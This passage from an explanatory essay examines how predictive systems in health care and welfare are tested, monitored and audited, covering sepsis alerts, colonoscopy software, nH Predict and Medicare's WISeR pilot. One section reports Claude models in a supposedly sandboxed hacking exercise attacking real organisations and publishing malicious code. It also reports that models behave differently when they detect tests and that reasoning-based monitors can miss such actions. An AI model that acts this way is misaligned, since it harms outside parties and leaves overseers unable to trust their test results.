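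People who weigh these outcomes very differently can still approve of the same system if injuries fall and neither investigations nor removals rise. The Colorado results come fairly close to this, though the doubt about removals remains. The Northampton results don't, because placements rose. To judge them, researchers would have to follow all the randomly assigned children in both groups for some years and compare their injuries, schooling and time apart from their parents. The comparison should not be limited to children who were removed, because nobody can tell which of them would have stayed at home without the score.

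## Whether a tested result holds after the trial

If researchers followed the Northampton children for several years, they might have good evidence about a score that the county no longer used. By then the developer could have replaced the model, different families could be coming to the agency's attention, and supervisors could have stopped looking at the scores. Every trial has this weakness, because researchers test one version of a system, in one place and period, with particular users, and a decider later relies on the result for other people. Drugs can also stop working, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic, but a predictive system can lose its benefit in more ways.

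### Changes in patients and data

A predictive system relies on associations in past data, such as the one between fever and infection. Statisticians call it distribution shift when later cases differ from those in the data. In 2021, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described an example from the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a commercial sepsis alert. When COVID-19 arrived, many patients had fevers without bacterial sepsis. The alert went off too often, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

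A change in the mix of patients can reduce the share of alarms that are genuine, even if a system's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With Yang's sepsis system, about one alarm in five was genuine when 100 patients in 1,000 had sepsis. If a hospital starts using it on healthier wards, where only 20 in 1,000 have sepsis, the system will raise 371 alarms per 1,000 patients, of which 18, or about one in 20, will be genuine. Doctors would then have good reason to stop reading the alarms.

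Results can also fail to carry over to another hospital. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and some hospitals use software that marks possible polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors using such software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients, compared with 36.7% for doctors without it. When Zhou's unit at Stanford tried one of these products for three months, the rates were 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

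That may have been a mistake. The odds ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.56. It was above 1 despite the raw rates, presumably because the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The gain in the combined trials corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.39, well inside that interval, so the Stanford doctors couldn't tell whether the software didn't help them or their test was too small to detect a benefit.

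The benefit may also depend on who uses the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same product at three Norwegian clinics. With the software, inexperienced doctors found polyps in more patients, but experienced doctors did not. The Norwegian patients included people with inflammatory bowel disease, whom other studies often leave out. Precancerous growths in people with this disease may not look like the ones in the software's training data.

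### Updates to the software

A drug approved ten years ago has the same chemistry today, but a developer may retrain a neural network every few months. If each change required a new application, developers might leave known faults in place. The FDA therefore accepts predetermined change control plans. In its original application, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and introduce them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again, but a significant change outside the plan may require a new application.

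Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, point out that the FDA's principles for monitoring seem to focus on how well a system predicts. An update can improve the predictions but undo the benefit found in a trial. For example, a new version of the ECG network might rank patients slightly more accurately but give almost everyone a higher score. At the old threshold, it might flag 25% of patients instead of 9%, and doctors would probably take the more frequent alerts less seriously. The developer could raise the threshold to keep the share at 9%, but some of the flagged patients would be different, and nobody would have tested whether extra attention helps them.

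### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A system's accuracy can even rise because it is doing harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a clinic that wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the clinic stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy, so these patients die even sooner without it, and the model's predictions become more accurate.

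With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Patients | Alive after six months if all are treated | Alive after six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 80 |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months. To see what happens to the model's accuracy, take the measure that Edelson and colleagues used for early warning scores, here the probability that a survivor had a better forecast than a patient who died. For a model with only two possible forecasts, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 60 of the 100 patients who died had fast-growing ones, so the measure was

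(0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60

Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives

(0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71

Anyone who tracked only this figure would conclude that the model was working better than ever.

A clinic might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps. When a doctor acts on a warning and prevents the predicted harm, the warning can look like a false alarm and make the model seem less accurate.

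Comparing the forecasts with actual survival rates would show that something had changed. The model predicted that 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. But the forecasts would also be wrong if treatment had improved, so the comparison doesn't show whether patients are better or worse off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model whose forecasts match survival rates both before and after its introduction has made no difference to how patients fare. Retraining the model on the recent deaths could make matters worse, because it would then predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, and withholding radiotherapy would seem even more reasonable.

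The proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and that the clinic previously treated either everybody or nobody. The clinic is hypothetical, but doctors do make decisions of this kind. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is unlikely to help. This suggests that such scores could harm patients without anybody noticing, but it isn't evidence that they have.

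A randomised trial that counted deaths would expose the imaginary clinic's mistake, but only for the treatments available at the time. For example, researchers might show that patients with poor forecasts lose nothing by going without an old drug. If a better drug then comes out and the clinic keeps following the score, these patients won't get it. They will die about when the model predicted, so its forecasts will still look right.

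### Whether doctors lose their skill

Using a system can also change how people work without it. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked only at the 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors did without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

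Doctors who expect software to mark polyps may search less actively. Zhou mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when such software was on.

The Polish study compared two periods rather than two randomised groups, so Sánchez lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients as other possible explanations. Women made up 62% of patients in the first period and 55% in the second, but doctors find adenomas more often in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which could matter a good deal. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not fall, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

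The Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a replication. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, and Pedersen and colleagues counted how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, but not between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced group performed about the same in the last phase as in the first. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) therefore looks unlikely.

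Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were using the software for some patients during the months when they did worse without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their trial wasn't randomised either, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

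Even a temporary loss would matter when the software broke down, and it could also distort the trials. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether doctors in the control arms of earlier trials did worse because they were using the software for other patients. In the combined trials, the software's advantage was 8 points. If unaided detection had fallen by 6 points, as in Poland, the detection rate with the software would be only 2 points higher than it was before the software existed. Zhou thinks this idea is hard to support without checking each trial's design, particularly whether the doctors in the control arm had used the software before.

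### People who learn what a score rewards

People can change many of the facts that go into a welfare or credit score, whereas patients can't change what their polyps look like. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who could receive certain benefits. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that, after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many households began to score just below the cut-off. A validation study from before that time would have overstated how well the score identified poor families afterwards.

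People can adapt to a score in ways other than cheating, which deciders often cite as a reason for secrecy. The Colorado child protection score counts a household's past contact with the agency. A struggling mother who learned this might avoid asking for help, and her children could then be in more danger while their score stayed low. The trial there would probably have missed such an effect, because many families never learned that anyone had reported them, let alone that a score existed. If word did spread through the county, fewer families would ask for help whether or not the team saw their scores, so comparing the trial's two arms would not reveal the harm. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole counties to use the score or not, and then compare them.

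Developers can retrain a model after people adapt to it, and van Amsterdam and colleagues cite research on when repeated retraining stabilizes. But stability means only that the model's predictions have stopped getting worse, so the mother might still be avoiding the agency.

### AI models that may respond to being tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, says it has become more common for general-purpose AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before a model's release.

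*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes four incidents involving the opposite confusion, in which a supposed simulation was connected to the real world. Testers gave Claude models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left the internet connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, a version called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it.

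Anthropic first said that the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a warning against reading such behaviour in human terms, for example as self-deception. The warning compares research on scheming by AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s. Whatever went on inside the model, its behaviour in earlier tests was a poor guide to what it did here, since Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

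The company then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, and 33% for a later one, Claude Mythos 5.1. A hospital or bank that had tested the earlier version would have learned little about Mythos 5. The program running the exercise tried to provoke the models, so these percentages don't estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had also written, correctly this time, that some part of the situation was fake.

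The comparison with drugs is weaker for models that behave differently when they detect a test. Drug researchers often keep patients and doctors from knowing who has received the real drug, because they might react to that knowledge. The drug itself can't react to being in a trial, but these models can, so researchers would have to hide the test from the model as well. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, and it detects nine tests in ten. Testers would see harm in only 0.5% of their tests, a tenth of the real rate, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

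None of this applies to the ECG network, which receives a tracing and no information about whether the patient is in a trial. A general-purpose model could also go through a randomised trial on real cases in a hospital, where little would distinguish the trial from ordinary work. Such a trial would measure common effects well, such as whether patients recover sooner. But nobody should wait for a field trial to reveal rare and serious harms, such as a model attacking another company's computers, so people still depend on artificial tests for these. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

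### What monitoring can restore

Defenders of testing can reply that a decision-maker doesn't have to rely on an old result, but can keep monitoring the system and switch it off if it stops helping. Some of this monitoring takes little effort. A hospital can count alerts every week, and a sudden jump in that count would have exposed the problem in Michigan.

Accuracy is harder to interpret, since it can rise while patients are dying unnecessarily. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore want hospitals to track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment as well. But if deaths fall after a hospital introduces an alert, the cause could be a new drug or a mild winter. Identifying the cause was also difficult in the Polish study.

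The best remedy is to randomise again, which van Amsterdam and colleagues would do by giving some staff access to the system and others not. Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%, as in the Taiwanese trial, researchers would need about 12,000 patients in each arm, even if they randomised individual patients. If the alert still worked as well as before, about 85 patients in the arm without it would die who would have lived with it. Hospitals could instead withhold the alert from only 5% of patients. They would then need about 6,900 patients without it, and the expected number of these additional deaths would fall to 48, but the study would have to include about 138,000 patients in total. The developer might release another version before they had enrolled that many. A new version could also appear before researchers had counted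 interval cancers, which can take up to two years.

Some kinds of randomisation disadvantage patients less. When a health service can't install a system everywhere at once, it can choose at random which hospitals get it first. After an update, it can compare the new version with the old one, so that nobody goes without the system. The difference between two versions is likely to be small, though, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Repeated trials can also mislead if doctors have lost skill by depending on the system. A new trial that takes it away from half of them will show a large benefit, even if patients do no better than before anyone used it.

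Finding out what general-purpose models have done can be a large task. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed some relevant ones. It found the fourth incident only in August 2026, seven months after it happened, and then extended the search to about 481 million records. Monitors that block actions as they happen would help more, and Anthropic reports that its new ones reliably catch this behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning and actions afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated.

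Monitoring can keep a good trial result up to date only if somebody preserves a fair comparison. In Colorado, the agency made the score available for every household when the trial ended, which left it without a control group. If workers there have since begun to ignore the score, or to trust it too much, the agency can't tell from hospital records alone how the children would have fared without it. It could have kept hiding the score in, for example, one case in ten. Learning much from so few cases would have taken years, but the benefit was so uncertain that those families would not have lost much.

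## Whether outsiders can tell if a decider deserves trust

Even if the Colorado agency had kept a control group, the families would have had to rely on the agency's own account of the results. Trust in a decider is warranted only if the people affected, or someone acting for them, can find out how the decider behaves and what it stands to gain. In four cases from American health care, outsiders learned this late or only in part.

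### Prompts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion made software that doctors used to keep patient records and that showed them prompts about treatment. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion had asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create a prompt that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the prompt and helped design it.

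Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker. The government also alleged that drug companies had paid for thirteen other prompts, and Practice Fusion settled those claims without a finding of liability. The drug companies allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind the prompts and the criteria for showing them, and sometimes drafted the wording. Some of the prompts departed from accepted medical standards.

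Doctors who saw the prompts couldn't see that an opioid maker had paid for them. A doctor who asked why a prompt appeared might have been told, truthfully, that her patient had reported pain for three months and that a guideline recommended reviewing the treatment. She still wouldn't have known that a marketing department had picked the guideline. A doctor who knew the field well might have found the advice odd, but it took a criminal investigation to establish who had paid for it. A trial could also have missed the problem if its endpoint was whether doctors followed the prompt, since that was what the opioid maker wanted.

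Doctors couldn't rely on certification as a sign of an honest supplier either. In allegations unrelated to opioids, the government said Practice Fusion had got its software certified by concealing that several versions lacked a required function for exporting patients' records, and had later disabled the function altogether.

The settlement required Practice Fusion to publish documents about its conduct and hire an independent organisation to approve any future sponsored prompt. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* reports a later dispute over whether the company had broken this agreement. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) notes that the settlement identified the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X", so a doctor who read it couldn't tell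 whose drugs she had been encouraged to prescribe.

### The developer's figures for a sepsis alert

A developer can mislead hospitals without taking secret payments. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a sepsis model into its software. In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays from before the COVID-19 pandemic at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used the software. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 on the measure that Edelson and colleagues used for early warning scores, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had it.

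A different threshold would have changed the last three figures but not the 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Epic may still have reported its figures honestly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with results from 0.47 to 0.83, the highest of which matches Epic's best figure. Some of the spread may also come from how researchers evaluate the model. It updates a patient's score throughout the stay, but many studies judge it only once per patient, for example by the highest score, so a warning that arrives after doctors have started treatment can count as a success.

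An explanation might have shown a doctor that a score had risen because she had just ordered antibiotics, and so that the alert gave her no new information. But explanations of alerts could not have shown her that the model missed most cases of sepsis, because the missed cases produced no alerts to explain. The Michigan researchers discovered this by comparing scores with diagnoses, without needing Epic to tell them how the model worked.

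Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports values from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version is an improvement, since its lowest value is about as good as the highest outside result for the old one. But false alarms are still common, and performance varied so much between institutions that the researchers advise each one to run its own test. They also say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without doing so. A patient can't assume, then, that her hospital has tested the alert just because researchers have tested it elsewhere.

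### nH Predict and the patients who didn't appeal

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert wants it to find sepsis, but an insurer's interests are less close to the patient's. This is particularly true in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so they generally keep what they don't spend on care. UnitedHealth, the largest of them, owns naviHealth, which developed nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and forecasts how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital.

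Families of former patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict to override doctors, and that it knew only about 0.2% of patients appealed, although about 90% of appeals succeeded.

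Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the forecast. Those who missed it risked discipline. On a stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. Even so, if one patient stayed an extra week, others would have had to leave earlier to make up for it.

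UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. When the suit began, it said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The remaining claims depend on whether nH Predict made the decisions. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make them.

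If UnitedHealth had told Lokken's family that similar patients usually went home sooner, they could have argued that he was not like those patients. They still would not have learned about the staff target, which matters more to whether anybody was free to disagree with the forecast. The public learned about it from journalists who obtained internal documents, and the lawsuit is now bringing out more. In September 2025 the judge refused to limit the first stage of disclosure to the named plaintiffs' own cases, and a March 2026 order granted six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of requests at least in part, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports.

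By late summer 2026, no court had decided whether the allegations were true. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the case as a class action. In August the two sides were also arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a new defence against the claim that members overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

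The "90% error rate" that social media posts attribute to the algorithm comes from the lawsuit, which bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It would be right only if the few people who appealed had typical cases. To see how little the figure proves, let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that they win. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong lies between

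*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

With the lawsuit's numbers, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The lower figure is correct if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and the upper if all of those denials were wrong.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has better data. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals, so between 17% and 99% of the refusals were wrong. This lower limit is high enough to be worrying, though it would fall somewhat if some patients won only because their doctors sent in a missing document. The inspector general still concludes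 that some patients were refused care they needed.

NaviHealth handled half of these requests, refused 14% of them and lost 97% of the appeals. If patients appealed its refusals as often as those of other reviewers, the other reviewers must have lost about 92% of their appeals, so most of the problem can't be specific to naviHealth or its algorithm. The data cover admissions, not decisions to end a stay, and include refusals in which nH Predict may have played no part.

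A high reversal rate doesn't show that the appeals system protects patients, either. If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 stays, then at the rates above, 171 patients win their appeals and the other 829 don't get the stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* puts the average payment for such a stay at $16,000 in traditional Medicare. At that price, the insurer saves about $13 million, minus whatever it spends on other care for these patients, so it could afford to grant every appeal.

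Differences between insurers are more informative than the overall reversal rate. For rehabilitation hospitals, reversal rates ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*. A regulator has good reason to ask whether the insurer at 86% refuses requests too readily or reverses its refusals too easily.

### Medicare's pilot with paid reviewers

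In traditional Medicare, the financial incentive is the opposite, because the government pays for each service and doctors earn more by doing more. They have rarely needed approval in advance. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In each of six states, a technology company uses AI to help review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors may treat a patient without asking first, but they then face a review, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025).

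The government has a reasonable case for trying this pilot. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending, and an unnecessary operation can harm the patient as well as waste money. In *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, Yaver (2026) firmly criticizes the pilot as a remedy but accepts that overuse is a real problem, costing more than $100 billion a year by some estimates.

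Her main worry, besides delays, is how the companies earn their money. CMS pays them a share of the spending they prevent, up to 20% according to Terzo's *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (2026). Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the safeguards. A human clinician must review every denial, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay.

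Appeals are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000, the company's share of the savings is 20%, and patients appeal and win 17% of the time, as they did over nursing facilities. The company earns nothing if it approves the treatment. If it wrongly refuses, it earns $200 unless the patient appeals and wins, so it makes about $166 on average. To remove this incentive, CMS would have to fine the company about $970 for each reversed denial as well as withholding the $200. The quality scores may also reduce the incentive, but they would have to detect wrongful denials that nobody appeals.

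The payment terms were public from the start. Yaver recounts an April report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, which found that approval of routine care in Washington State was taking as long as 15 to 20 days instead of three. But CMS's own records of the companies' performance came out only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, announced the release of about 1,000 pages in September. Terzo reports that, according to these records, two of the companies turned down 5,944 requests in three months and one request waited 83 days for an answer. The number of refusals is hard to interpret without the total number of requests and some idea of how many refusals were justified.

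Letters released in October are more informative. In February, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, when the limit was three. In March, it told the Washington company that providers had complained about blank or incomplete letters, and mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". Two companies replied, blaming mostly technical trouble and a rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. They do show that CMS noticed problems within weeks and threatened to withhold one company's pay, as a regulator should, but patients learned this only because someone else sued.

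Explaining each decision would have helped here. A doctor who gets a refusal letter with no reasons can't tell whether to send another scan, appeal, or choose a different treatment. But even fully explaining every refusal would not show whether a company refuses too often, because it can find a plausible reason for almost any refusal.

The first results came in October. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the raw changes:

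| | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for review but never included | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz takes the last row as a sign that the reviews caused the drop, because the change there was not statistically significant. But use of the services in that row also fell by about 7% relative to the other states, so something else may account for part of the decline. The data include patients who aren't on Medicare, which would make the effect on Medicare patients look smaller than it was. The decline also weakened in the second three months.

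Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The companies' share of the savings doesn't depend on which it was unless a patient appeals. A fall of 20% is therefore good evidence that the pilot reduces spending, but it isn't evidence that the companies deserve patients' trust.

### Evidence that doesn't wait for a complaint

Appeals reveal mistakes only in the denials that patients contest. A regulator could have doctors with no stake in the result review a random sample of the denials nobody appealed. With 400 cases, the estimated share of wrong denials would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, compared with a range of 17% to 99%. The inspector general has urged CMS to collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it, which would make such samples easy to draw.

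Independent validation works similarly, but only for people who have both the system's outputs and the outcomes. Michigan's hospital had both for the Epic model. Patients don't have this data, and rival researchers may not get access to it, so outsiders depend on hospitals being willing to test the systems they have bought and publish embarrassing results.

Lawsuits give outsiders limited information about whether a company deserves trust, partly because they can take years. Doctors were responding to Practice Fusion's sponsored prompts by 2014, but the company didn't settle until 2020, and the nH Predict case has gone three years without a ruling on the main allegation. For much of that time, a patient could have learned nothing from the courts about whether to trust either company. Lawsuits force companies to produce documents, and the threat of being sued may make them more careful. But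 a company that has never been sued may be honest or may have concealed its misconduct.

Outsiders could learn more from liability that a developer accepts in advance, such as a promise to refund a hospital's fees if the system detects much less sepsis there than advertised. The promise would cost the developer little if its figures were right for that hospital and a lot if they were wrong, so a developer with inflated figures would hesitate to make it. Patients could understand why the promise matters without understanding the model.

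Professional duties are supposed to help as well, since a doctor who approves a bad decision puts her licence at risk. This is presumably why WISeR requires a clinician to review every denial. But a doctor's signature doesn't prove that she thought about the case. Potter mentions a lawsuit alleging that another insurer, Cigna, used a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors' duties didn't protect the patients whose claims they rejected. Professional duties also couldn't help Practice Fusion's users, who may have been conscientious but didn't know who had written the advice.

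Outsiders could test a claim of human review by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the system. If clinicians reviewed 10,000 recommended denials and overruled none, either the system would be almost perfect or the review would be a formality. A decider can publish both figures without revealing how its model works.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside audit could combine these checks, and governments are beginning to ask for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta,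 Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

These arrangements are aimed at developers of general-purpose models, so they wouldn't have caught a staff target at naviHealth. Under the White House agreement, companies hire their own auditors, which raises the question of what the audits are worth. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline, so companies can choose their auditors before the standards are set.

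A company can also influence an audit by choosing the question. In November 2026 UnitedHealth released a review of how its insurance unit writes the medical criteria for coverage. The review found few faults but did not examine how the company applies the criteria to patients, which is what the nH Predict lawsuit is about (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*). An earlier, external audit looked at home visits that critics accused of producing inflated diagnoses to increase Medicare's payments. UnitedHealth said the auditors had found support in patients' medical records for almost 97% of the diagnoses (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported*). This is useful evidence about the home visits, but not about refusals of care.

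How much a good audit result should reassure anyone depends on how likely a bad company would be to get one. Suppose that half of all insurers treat patients fairly, and that 95% of these would pass an audit. If the insurers choose the questions, perhaps 90% of the unfair ones would pass too. The chance that an insurer which passed is fair would then be

0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

which is hardly better than before the audit. If the auditor picked cases at random and only 20% of the unfair insurers passed, the chance would rise to 83%. The audit report might look much the same in both situations, so an outsider needs to know who set the questions and chose the cases.

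How auditors are paid also matters, according to a randomised experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and their factories went on to pollute less.

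The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Measuring smoke a second time is also easier than deciding whether a refusal of care was reasonable. Still, the result is a strong reason not to let companies pick their own auditors. A regulator could charge insurers or developers a levy, assign auditors from an approved list, and send a second team to repeat some of the work without warning. Repeat visits might also catch a developer that disabled a function after certification, as Practice Fusion allegedly did.

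An auditor assigned to naviHealth in this way could review a random sample of denials, compare the dates coverage ended with the dates nH Predict forecast, and read the instructions and targets managers gave their staff. If coverage nearly always ended on the forecast day, even for patients whose doctors had recorded complications, it would be hard to believe that the tool was only a guide. The auditor could check this without knowing why nH Predict had forecast 17 days for one patient and 25 for another.

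## Whether explanations and readable models protect people better

If an auditor found that naviHealth's staff treated its forecasts as orders, a regulator might tell the company to replace the tool with an interpretable model or to attach an explanation to every forecast. Replacing the tool would help patients only if the interpretable model predicted about as well, and adding explanations would help them only if people made better decisions after reading them.

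### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, calls the widely assumed trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easy it is to understand a myth. Whether someone repays a loan, for example, depends partly on illnesses, divorces and lost jobs that no credit file could predict. Once a model has used what the file contains, extra complexity adds little accuracy, and many quite different models perform about equally well. Rudin argues that when there are many such models, at least one is probably simple.

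Rudin's team tried this in a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, with data on about 10,000 loan applicants and 23 facts about each. The team's model combines ten subscores into a final score. It classified 73.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 73% for the best opaque model. IBM's entry used only six questions and still classified 71.8% correctly, but it was much worse at ranking applicants. It scored 0.62 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, while Rudin's model scored 0.81. A very short model may therefore be good enough for accepting or refusing people but a poor guide to who should pay a higher rate.

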